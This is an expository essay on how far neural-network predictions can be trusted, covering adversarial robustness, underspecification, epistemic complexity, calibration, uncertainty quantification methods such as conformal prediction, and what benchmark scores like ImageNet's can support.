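Small changes to a network's inputs can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a single unit has 3,072 inputs, the number in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts each input by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the unit's sum, the sum rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is only 0.01 × 0.03 × √3,072, or about 0.017. An attack can therefore succeed even when random camera noise of the same size would have almost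 no effect.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which programmers attack the training images and teach the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly, three percentage points more than the previous record. The best ordinary networks classify nearly 100% of unaltered images correctly. They predicted from the trend across networks of different sizes that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

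One study showed people the attacked images that had fooled its network, and estimated that about 10% of them no longer fit their original labels because the attack had changed what people saw. So the usual 3% limit on changes to an image doesn't guarantee that the changes are imperceptible, and part of the apparent failure of networks comes from faulty test images.

Progress since then has been modest, and adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network correctly classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary network correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. When Bunzel matched each robust network to an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the robust networks were less accurate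 on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the kind of attack.

Robustness can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. Some programs can certify that no change below a given size will alter a network's answer for a particular image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that, for handwritten digits, the seeds with the best certified robustness on one set of test images also tended to do best on another, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation was weak. Choosing the seed that tests best is therefore not a dependable way to get a robust network.

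### Underspecification

Breiman noticed that very different models can be equally accurate. After training a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently under stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular kind of behaviour. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also adapted a larger network, BiT, to the same task 30 times, varying only the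 seed and how they set the starting weights. The table gives the average percentage of images classified correctly, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
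| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how it would do on altered ones. Even on ordinary images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average, although their scores were nearly identical.

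D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a network learns the wrong rule because that rule works on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it on the same images would probably produce the same fault, because the marks did help predict the diagnoses in those images. With underspecification, some copies of a network may be sound and others not, and the difference doesn't show up on the standard test. The team found signs of this in ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from retinal photographs. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test.

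Equation-based models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts, not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5).

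The two versions fit the early data equally well but lead to very different epidemics. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people each case infects at the start. One version has R = 3 and a peak of about 30% of the population, while the other has R = 1.4 and a peak of less than 5%.

Epidemiologists can resolve the ambiguity with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious and surveys of how often people meet. The weights of ResNet-50 do not correspond to anything that anyone could measure separately, so the most direct remedy is to test each copy under the conditions that matter.

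Simple statistical models are less secure than readers might infer from Scorzato's account of logistic regression, because the coefficients are unique only once someone has chosen the features. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants fall into groups that nearly always occur together, and each model used a different selection of variants to represent the same groups. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's scores on the two populations was only 0.135. Breiman had warned of similar instability when statisticians cut a logistic regression from 15 variables to four.

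Later studies of language models have had mixed results. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found that training was highly consistent from one seed to another, apart from a few outliers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found larger differences when they tested networks on something new. They had trained 278 small networks on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another.

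Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, the networks' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 networks with the lowest original loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on the mixed questions. Training two weak networks to imitate the internal activity of a strong one raised their accuracy to about 28%, but training them to imitate its outputs did not help. The evidence that the seed affects accuracy comes from a small artificial problem, although imitating internal activity also helped in two of the language models that van der Wal and colleagues had studied. The two papers are compatible if seeds matter little for tasks resembling the training data and more for unfamiliar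 ones.

### Measuring how much a model assumes

If a network's outputs depend on details that nobody understands, a complete statement of its assumptions has to include those details. On this basis, Scorzato defines a model's epistemic complexity as the length of the shortest available statement, in any language, of all the assumptions needed to derive its results. The statement must also connect the model's terms to measurable quantities.

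Scorzato estimates that a typical traditional model needs between 100 and 10,000 characters, including its background science. Listing the river network's roughly 300,000 weights to five digits each would take about 1.5 million characters. Stating the training procedure and training data instead would take even more, because twenty years of daily rainfall, temperature and evaporation for 602 catchments is about 13 million numbers. Equation-based models can also exceed Scorzato's range. CaRT+, for example, has 35 parameters per catchment, or 21,070 for Britain.

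If simple rules were enough to predict how training would turn out, only those rules would count towards a network's complexity. Its complexity therefore depends on which results someone wants to derive. For example, someone can predict that a newly trained ResNet-50 will score about 76% on ordinary images without knowing its random seed, but the seed matters for predicting its score on pixelated images or its answer for a particular photograph.

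One objection is that length depends on language, since someone could invent a word that means "all of Newtonian mechanics" and state the theory in one word. Scorzato replies that such shortcuts usually rely on terms that no one can measure, and gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs.

Let ξ₀ be a number that describes each picture, ranging from 0 when the network classifies it as a cat with full confidence to 1 when it classifies it as a dog with full confidence. This number is easy to find because it is essentially the output of the network's last layer. The entire network then reduces to a rule with one parameter, w = 1/2, which gives "cat" if ξ₀ is less than w and "dog" otherwise.

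The rule is short because ξ₀ already includes all the network's computation. It indicates whether the network will classify a picture as a cat, not whether the picture shows one. Scorzato calls pictures classified this way "p-cats" and asks whether people, who can judge colours only with limited precision, could measure p-cat-ness by looking at a picture. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity cannot take confidently different values for two things that look the same. Adversarial examples show that ξ₀ can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after an invisible change. It is therefore not measurable, and the one-parameter statement cannot be used to judge the network's complexity. A short statement in measurable terms might still exist, but nobody has found one, so the ordinary description of the network remains the best estimate of its complexity.

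*Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a review from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, praises the paper but finds this definition close to circular, since it rules out exactly what adversarial examples do. The reviewer also sees no reason why a difference must be visible to be measurable. Scientists measure many things they can't see, and a computer can read pixel values exactly. Ordinary measurement also has to withstand random noise, not an opponent who chooses the worst possible error. In the single-unit example, random noise had about one fifty-fifth of the effect of a deliberate attack. If ξ₀ only has to withstand random noise, it might be measurable for most pictures.

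The reviewer also thinks adversarial examples are caused by a geometric effect, the concentration of measure. In a space with thousands of dimensions, under many probability distributions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts. A small step in the right direction can then take almost any picture across the boundary, whatever kind of model produced the boundary. The single unit supports this view, since a logistic regression on 3,072 pixel values would be vulnerable to the same attack.

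Scorzato's argument about ξ₀ depends only on the existence of adversarial examples, not on their cause. But if the reviewer is right, these examples are weaker evidence that neural networks are unusually sensitive. Geometry may not explain everything, because people still recognise about 90% of attacked images. However, that comparison favours people, since the attackers designed the images to fool a network.

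### Choosing between models

Scorzato uses epistemic complexity in a rule for choosing between models. Model A is better than model B on a given topic if A is no more complex and no less accurate than B, and is either simpler or more accurate. The state of the art consists of every model that no other model beats by this rule. Science progresses when a model drops out of the state of the art for good.

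The rule doesn't specify how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity, so it often doesn't identify a single best model. On American rivers, a single CaRT+ model scored higher than a single network, and its parameters take less space to list, so CaRT+ was better by this rule. On British rivers, the network scored slightly higher, so neither model was better by this rule. When Xia averaged three copies of each model, the network scored higher on American rivers too, so CaRT+ was no longer better there.

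Scorzato gives three reasons why complexity makes reliability harder to assess. One is that nobody can review a list of assumptions too long to read. Scorzato equates a model's interpretability with its simplicity in this sense. A climate simulation may perform millions of operations that no one could follow, but they are determined by a much shorter set of equations that scientists can examine.

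Another difference concerns error estimates, which require a scientist to decide which rival models to take seriously. With simple models, specialists tend to agree on which ones to consider. A complex network has countless variants that are about as simple and accurate, and it is hard to say which of them to include. Scorzato thinks this is a problem for both Bayesian and frequentist estimates.

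The remaining reason is about progress. When a simple model fails, there are few places to look for the fault. A small adjustment can usually rescue a complex model, but it is hard to tell what the adjustment has made worse. For example, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is easy to miss unless someone makes Bunzel's comparison. Scorzato adds that traditional science owes part of its credibility to a long record of clear improvements. Breiman saw progress in machine learning too, but he measured it by predictive accuracy, which had risen dramatically in 15 years.

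The HLRS reviewer complains that Scorzato doesn't say what to do when no traditional model is available. The rule gives no grounds for rejecting a network when no simpler model is equally accurate, and Scorzato accepts this. For future research, the paper suggests using networks to discover measurable features and then building simpler models from them, or concentrating on tasks where training can cover almost every possible input, such as reading printed characters in a few fonts. Neither suggestion helps someone who has to decide today whether to rely on a network for a more open-ended task.

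### Are simpler models more reliable?

Scorzato says only that complexity affects reliability indirectly, but the HLRS reviewer takes the argument to imply that a more complex model is less reliable, all else being equal. The evidence does not support that as a general rule. A tank model with one hole is simpler than a model with two, but it fails as soon as the water reaches the upper hole. Breiman's forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets in the comparison. HBV has only 15 parameters, yet its performance fell sharply on unseen events.

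The claim that simplicity makes reliability easier to assess is more plausible, but it depends on the method of assessment. The reviewer is surprised that Scorzato never discusses cross-validation, arguably the standard way to estimate errors in machine learning. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a score on held-out cases is likely to be from the true accuracy, doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a scientist can use it on a network with a billion weights without understanding any of them. The reviewer concedes, though, that cross-validation also assumes independent cases from a single distribution, an assumption that usually fails in practice.

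When conditions change, a scientist needs to know which of a model's assumptions still hold, and this is easier to check if the model has only a few meaningful ones. An epidemiologist can measure how long patients stay infectious and discard a version of the SIR model that assumes a different period. An eye clinic with a new type of camera can't tell from a neural network's weights whether it will work on the new images, so the clinic has to test the network on photographs from that camera.

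## What error bars on a neural network's predictions assume

A network that classifies images normally gives a confidence percentage with each answer. A clinic with a new camera might hope to skip testing the network on its photographs and have doctors check only the answers with low percentages. This would work if the percentage were low whenever the answer was likely to be wrong, and that depends on where the percentage comes from.

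### Confidence scores

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number, z, for each class. The softmax formula turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1 by dividing e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all the classes. If the numbers for three eye conditions are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network's answer is then the first condition, with a confidence score of 84%, but the formula does not take into account how often such answers are right.

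Whether a network's confidence scores are reliable has to be checked against data. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a network gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60%, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

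Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a set of small images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network was overconfident, with a calibration error of 16.53%. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

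Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every z by the same number T, which the modeller chooses on held-out data. In the example above, T = 2 lowers the score from 84% to 63%. The largest z stays the largest, so the network's answers don't change. This adjustment cut the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.26%.

Overconfidence is no longer the rule for image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still found most models slightly overconfident on data similar to their training data. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. This pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. Temperature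 scaling also assumes that new images resemble those used to set the temperature, and on badly corrupted images it worsened the calibration of one of the newer networks.

Even a well-calibrated score may reveal little about an individual case. A classifier that is right 76% of the time could give every answer a score of 76%. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Binning can also hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have a score of 81% and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have a score of 89% and are right 81% of the time, the measured calibration error is zero. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that binning tends to make calibration look better than it is.

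A network that predicts a quantity, like the one for rivers, usually has no confidence score, so its error bars have to come from somewhere else.

### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian modeller treats the weights as uncertain. The modeller supplies a prior, the probability distribution for the weights before seeing the data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for any set of weights. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights in light of the data. To put an error bar on a prediction, the modeller draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each set, and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the results. Calculating the posterior exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so modellers approximate it.

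The prior is hard to justify, and the standard reply is that it stops mattering with enough data. Suppose someone measures a quantity N times with a noise variance of 1, and their prior is a bell curve with variance v. The posterior variance is then 1/(N + 1/v). After 100 measurements, a prior variance of 1 gives 0.0099 and a prior variance of 100 gives 0.0100, so two people who began with very different priors end up with nearly the same posterior variance.

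Scorzato points out that the theorems behind this reply do not apply when there are about as many parameters as data, or more. Suppose each of the 100 measurements is of a different quantity. Then N = 1 for every quantity, and the two priors give posterior variances of 0.50 and 0.99. The disagreement would be just as large with 10,000 measurements of 10,000 different quantities.

The theorems also assume that the model stays fixed while data accumulate. Scorzato argues that in practice labelled data are slow to collect and new models are easy to produce, so modellers often move on before they have enough data to judge the current model. Some theorems cover models with very many parameters, but they require most of the parameters to be close to zero, which is itself a strong assumption.

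How much this matters varies from one network to another. The river network's roughly 300,000 weights were fitted to about 4.4 million daily flows from Britain, although flows on neighbouring days are largely similar. If the data leave some weights undetermined, the prior affects the error bars only as far as those weights affect the predictions. But a modeller can't easily tell in advance which weights those are, and doesn't know independently what values would be plausible for any of them.

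### Ensembles

A simpler method is to train several copies of a network from different starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. This needs no prior, but it assumes that the copies disagree most where they are most likely to be wrong.

The copies of ResNet-50 described earlier show how this can fail. Each copy classified about 76% of ordinary images correctly, and two copies gave different answers on 16% of the images. They therefore agreed on 84%, but both could be right on at most 76%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 8%. An ensemble of those two would have shown no disagreement on those images. Equation-based models can share an error in the same way. Ten one-hole models of the tank, each fitted to a different dry year, would agree with one another and all miss the upper hole.

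In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) complain that physicists often report an ensemble's spread as its "uncertainty" when the ranges have no calibrated coverage and the spread does not come from a coherent posterior. They call this construct drift, which means calculating the uncertainty of one thing and using it to support a claim about another.

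Scorzato classes ensembles as frequentist methods, which are justified by how often a procedure would be right if it were repeated many times. He objects that frequentist estimates give the likely error on the assumption that the model is valid for some parameter values near the fitted ones, so they don't measure how probable it is that the model is any good. He thinks this is a particular problem for networks, because a little more training may move the weights to values where the earlier error analysis no longer applies. Training a second network to flag doubtful predictions doesn't help much, since the scientist then has to rely on the assumptions of both.

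### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is also a frequentist method, but it doesn't require the model to be valid. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the simplest version:

1. Train the network on part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. Run the network on those n cases and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
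3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the one in position (n + 1) × the target coverage, rounding up.
4. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration errors and a target coverage of 90%, the interval's half-width is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 4 millimetres a day and the network predicts a flow of 10, the interval runs from 6 to 14.

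This works because, if nothing sets the new case apart, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked by size with the other 99, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the position given by the rule is beyond the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide interval guarantees 90% coverage.

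The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the calibration cases and the new case must be the same whatever order they are listed in. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do names drawn from a hat without replacement. The method assumes nothing about the network, so if the network predicts badly, the intervals are wide but still contain the truth at the stated rate.

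Scorzato's objection that frequentist estimates presuppose the model therefore doesn't apply to conformal prediction, which instead assumes that the data are exchangeable. Daily river data are not exchangeable, for the same reason that they are not independent. Scorzato's more general point, that nobody can be sure future data will resemble past data, still applies.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Intervals that contain the true value for everyone in group A and no one in group B still have 90% coverage. Similarly, the intervals on a river forecast might contain the true value on every ordinary day and miss it in every flood. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible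 input without further assumptions.

The simplest version gives every prediction the same half-width. A modeller can instead divide each calibration error by a rough estimate of how difficult that case was, apply the rule to these scaled errors, and multiply the resulting half-width by the estimated difficulty of the new case. The spread of an ensemble's predictions can serve as the estimate. It doesn't have to be calibrated, and it makes the intervals more useful as long as it tends to be larger where errors are larger.

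Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

Scientists are still applying conformal prediction in new fields. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses it to put intervals around predicted radiation doses in radiotherapy planning. But as Trivedi and Nord note, the method can't separate random variation in the target from uncertainty that more data would remove. Finding out how much of the error comes from uncertain weights requires a method that analyzes the weights.

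### Varying the weights in a few directions

In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026), who had examined CovidSim, propose a method for putting error bars on a neural network's predictions. They start from a trained network and estimate how far its weights could move while the network still fits the data. This gives an approximate posterior, a bell curve centred on the trained weights.

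A bell curve over a million weights is too large to compute, so Edeling and Coveney restrict it to certain directions. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, for example raising one weight by 2 for every 1 taken off another. In most directions the loss hardly changes, but in a few a small step raises it sharply, which means that the data tightly constrain the weights in those directions. Edeling and Coveney let the weights vary only in the directions where the loss rises most sharply.

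Along each direction they keep, the posterior variance is 1/(βλ + 1/v). Here λ is the curvature of the average loss, v is the prior variance, and β sets how much the data count. The formula has the same form as the one for repeated measurements. They compare two choices of β:

- The standard Bayesian choice is N/s², where N is the number of training cases and s² is the noise variance. It adds up the evidence from every case.
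- Their alternative, mean-loss scaling, is 1/s². It uses the average error per case, so the variance doesn't shrink as N grows.

If λ = 1, v = 1 and s² = 0.01, mean-loss scaling gives a variance of about 0.01 for any number of cases. The standard choice gives 0.0002 for 50 cases and 0.00001 for 1,000.

Edeling and Coveney choose the number of directions by starting with one. They draw many sets of weights from the bell curve, run the network with each, and form 90% intervals from the results. They count how many held-out values fall inside the intervals, and add directions until at least 90% do. They tried this on an artificial wavy curve with added noise and on a standard dataset in which the network predicts the strength of concrete from eight features of the mixture.

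| Task | Weights | Training cases | Directions needed, mean-loss | Directions needed, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2,701 | 50 | 2 | 31 |
| Curve | 2,701 | 1,000 | 2 | 43 |
| Concrete | about 1 million | 927 | 3 | not reached by 50 |

With 50 directions, the standard intervals for concrete contained only about 60% of the held-out values. Needing many directions is itself a drawback, because the data barely constrain the weights in the later ones. Large steps in those directions can move the network so far from its trained state that the bell curve is no longer a good approximation. On the curve with 1,000 cases, the average prediction became visibly worse.

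Edeling and Coveney do not call the standard choice defective, since a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. It seems to perform poorly partly because of measurement noise. Their intervals come only from varying the weights, but the held-out values also contain noise, which more training data cannot remove. A conventional Bayesian interval for a new measurement would add the noise variance.

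They also tried a version that treats the network as linear near its trained weights. With d directions and noise variance s², the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is then at most d × s² under mean-loss scaling and d × s²/N under the standard choice. For 50 directions and 1,000 cases, the standard limit is a twentieth of the noise variance. Intervals that narrow should miss most noisy measurements, and the standard intervals, nominally 95%, contained only about 40% of them. Under mean-loss scaling, the limit is twice the noise variance with just two directions. The mean-loss intervals may therefore be about the right width largely because s² is built into them, and less because they measure how uncertain the weights are.

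The 90% coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure stopped when it reached that figure. For the concrete data, the same 103 held-out cases were used to choose the number of directions and to calculate the reported coverage. A fresh set of cases would be a better test, though even a good result would support the intervals only for data of the same kind. Conformal prediction could use the same 103 cases to guarantee 90% coverage for exchangeable data, by taking the 94th smallest error as the half-width. An advantage of Edeling and Coveney's intervals is that their width varies from one mixture to another, and a modeller with more held-out data could combine the two methods.

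Edeling and Coveney's last experiment used a network with about 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With its trained weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. Varying the weights in one, two and three directions with mean-loss scaling reduced the number of valid strings to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435, while the standard scaling made almost no difference. They present this as a study of sensitivity and didn't expect it to improve the network, which was already reasonably calibrated. But it shows that a scaling that works for predicting quantities can disrupt other tasks. Highfield adds that nobody has yet shown the method can detect false statements by a chatbot.

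### Ranges that experts can defend

The CovidSim team took the range for each parameter from outside the model, regardless of how well the model matched the death count. A latent period measured in patients is evidence about the disease, so it should still hold if the government changes its policy. If a new variant has a shorter latent period, an epidemiologist can change that one range and run the model again.

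Edeling and Coveney point out that it is hard to define a plausible prior for a neural network's weights, because the weights have no physical meaning. They therefore estimate the prior variance from the trained weights and choose the number of directions from held-out results. This means they set the width of their intervals entirely from one body of data. If conditions change, the modeller has to collect new cases and tune the method again.

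Expert ranges can still mislead, and CovidSim's intervals were too narrow because they left out errors in the model's structure. Intervals tuned on held-out data at least have to match some real outcomes, and their width reflects all the prediction errors on those data, including those caused by a badly chosen network. Tuning is probably the better safeguard for a forecaster who sees results every day under steady conditions. Someone forecasting the first months of a new epidemic has no held-out cases and needs ranges based on other evidence.

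Expert knowledge also helps people decide how to respond to a wide interval. Three parameters dominated CovidSim's predictions, and health officials can measure one of them, the delay before isolation, and try to shorten it. In the concrete network, 1,000 weights, about 0.1% of the total, similarly accounted for roughly 95% of the sensitivity, but no laboratory test of concrete would measure any of them.

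## What a test score can support

A scientist can test a network without knowing what its weights mean, by running it on held-out cases and counting its mistakes. The count covers only those cases, but people use it to support much larger claims, such as that the network will do as well next year, that a whole field is making progress, or that some part of human life can't be predicted.

### From the test cases to new ones

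The empirical error is the average error on the test cases. If a model f makes a prediction f(xᵢ) for each of N cases, and ℓ measures how far each prediction is from the correct answer yᵢ, then

empirical error = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a classifier, ℓ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. The expected error is the average of ℓ over the whole distribution that the cases come from, written E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. A scientist could measure it only with an unlimited supply of similar cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, give three conditions that together justify using the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error:

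- The test data are independent of the model, so nobody has used them to train it.
- The cases are independent draws from one distribution.
- There are enough cases.

A more precise claim needs more test cases. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, an error rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

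That interval relies on an approximation that works well for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires no approximation and doesn't depend on the observed error rate, so it gives a wider margin. Setting its bound, 2e^(−2Nδ²), equal to 0.05 gives δ = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points either way.

The margin grows again if the modeller tries 100 models on the same test and reports the best. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 estimates is off by more than δ, the modeller can allow each one only a 0.05% chance of being off by that much. The margin is then √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or about 6.4 points. It is wider because the best model may have been lucky on this test. If all 100 models had a true error of 5% and made their mistakes independently, the best would typically have a test error of about 3.3%. Networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the effect is usually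 smaller in practice.

This calculation assumes that the modeller fixed all 100 models before seeing any scores. Someone who uses each score to design the next model may need a much wider margin. A larger test set would help, but halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Grote and colleagues also point out that cases set aside for testing can't be used to train a better model.

Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker conditions are sometimes enough. Daily river flows are not independent, for example, but a hydrologist can still estimate a model's expected error if the statistical pattern of the flows stays the same over time.

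### Conclusions that go beyond the test

A benchmark is a fixed prediction task with shared data, a shared score and usually a public ranking of models. DARPA, a US military research agency, made this format standard in the late 1980s, after struggling to judge the progress of ambitious AI projects it had funded. In one such project, in 1966, researchers gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Machine-learning researchers now justify most new methods by showing that they beat earlier ones on a benchmark, and scientists use benchmarks in fields from meteorology to sociology.

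Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks with psychological tests. An employer who hires people by their intelligence scores assumes more than that they would score the same next week. Psychologists have a body of work on such assumptions, called validity theory. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether a particular conclusion from a score is valid, not whether the test is valid in itself. They distinguish five inferences:

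| Inference | Conclusion | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new cases of the same kind | The three conditions above |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and one kind of score is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its classes, and the score reflects success at it |
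| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and researchers have measured the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the scores by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

A large conclusion usually needs several of these inferences, and one failure can be enough to undermine it. Their procedure for checking a conclusion has four steps:

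1. State the conclusion precisely and break it into inferences.
2. List the conditions that each inference needs.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

The procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, or which other benchmarks are "relevant". Its main benefit is making researchers state assumptions they might otherwise skip. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately.

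### ImageNet and progress in image classification

In the ImageNet challenge, a program must assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer scientists took this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka use their procedure to examine whether that conclusion was justified.

Researchers had tuned their methods to the same test images for years, so the models were no longer independent of the test data. To test the effect, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images in 2019 by following the original procedure. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. Overuse of the old test could also explain a drop, but it would not predict the smaller drop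 they found for newer and more accurate models.

An ImageNet error of 3.57% does not show that a network will misclassify 3.57% of other photographs, even ones collected in nearly the same way. ImageNet scores are much better evidence that one network is better than another. In one study, 16 networks ranked in almost the same order on other image tasks as on ImageNet. In another, six algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet produced similar gains when retrained on a different dataset called ImageNot.

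The ranking doesn't show how large the improvements are. For the 3.57% figure, an answer counts as correct if the assigned label is among the network's five guesses. A network that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer is marked correct. About 20% of the images also fit more than one label. When experts listed every label that fitted, the differences between models shrank.

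A stable ranking is enough for researchers deciding which methods to develop, but an eye clinic needs to know how often a network will be wrong about the clinic's own patients.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A low score can be as hard to interpret as a high one. In 2017, sociologists invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Teams submitted 160 models, using data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large cities, with a focus on unmarried parents.

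The score works like the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency used for rivers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average of the training data. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.23 means that squared errors were 23% lower than those from predicting the average. Since √0.77 is about 0.88, the typical error was only 12% smaller.

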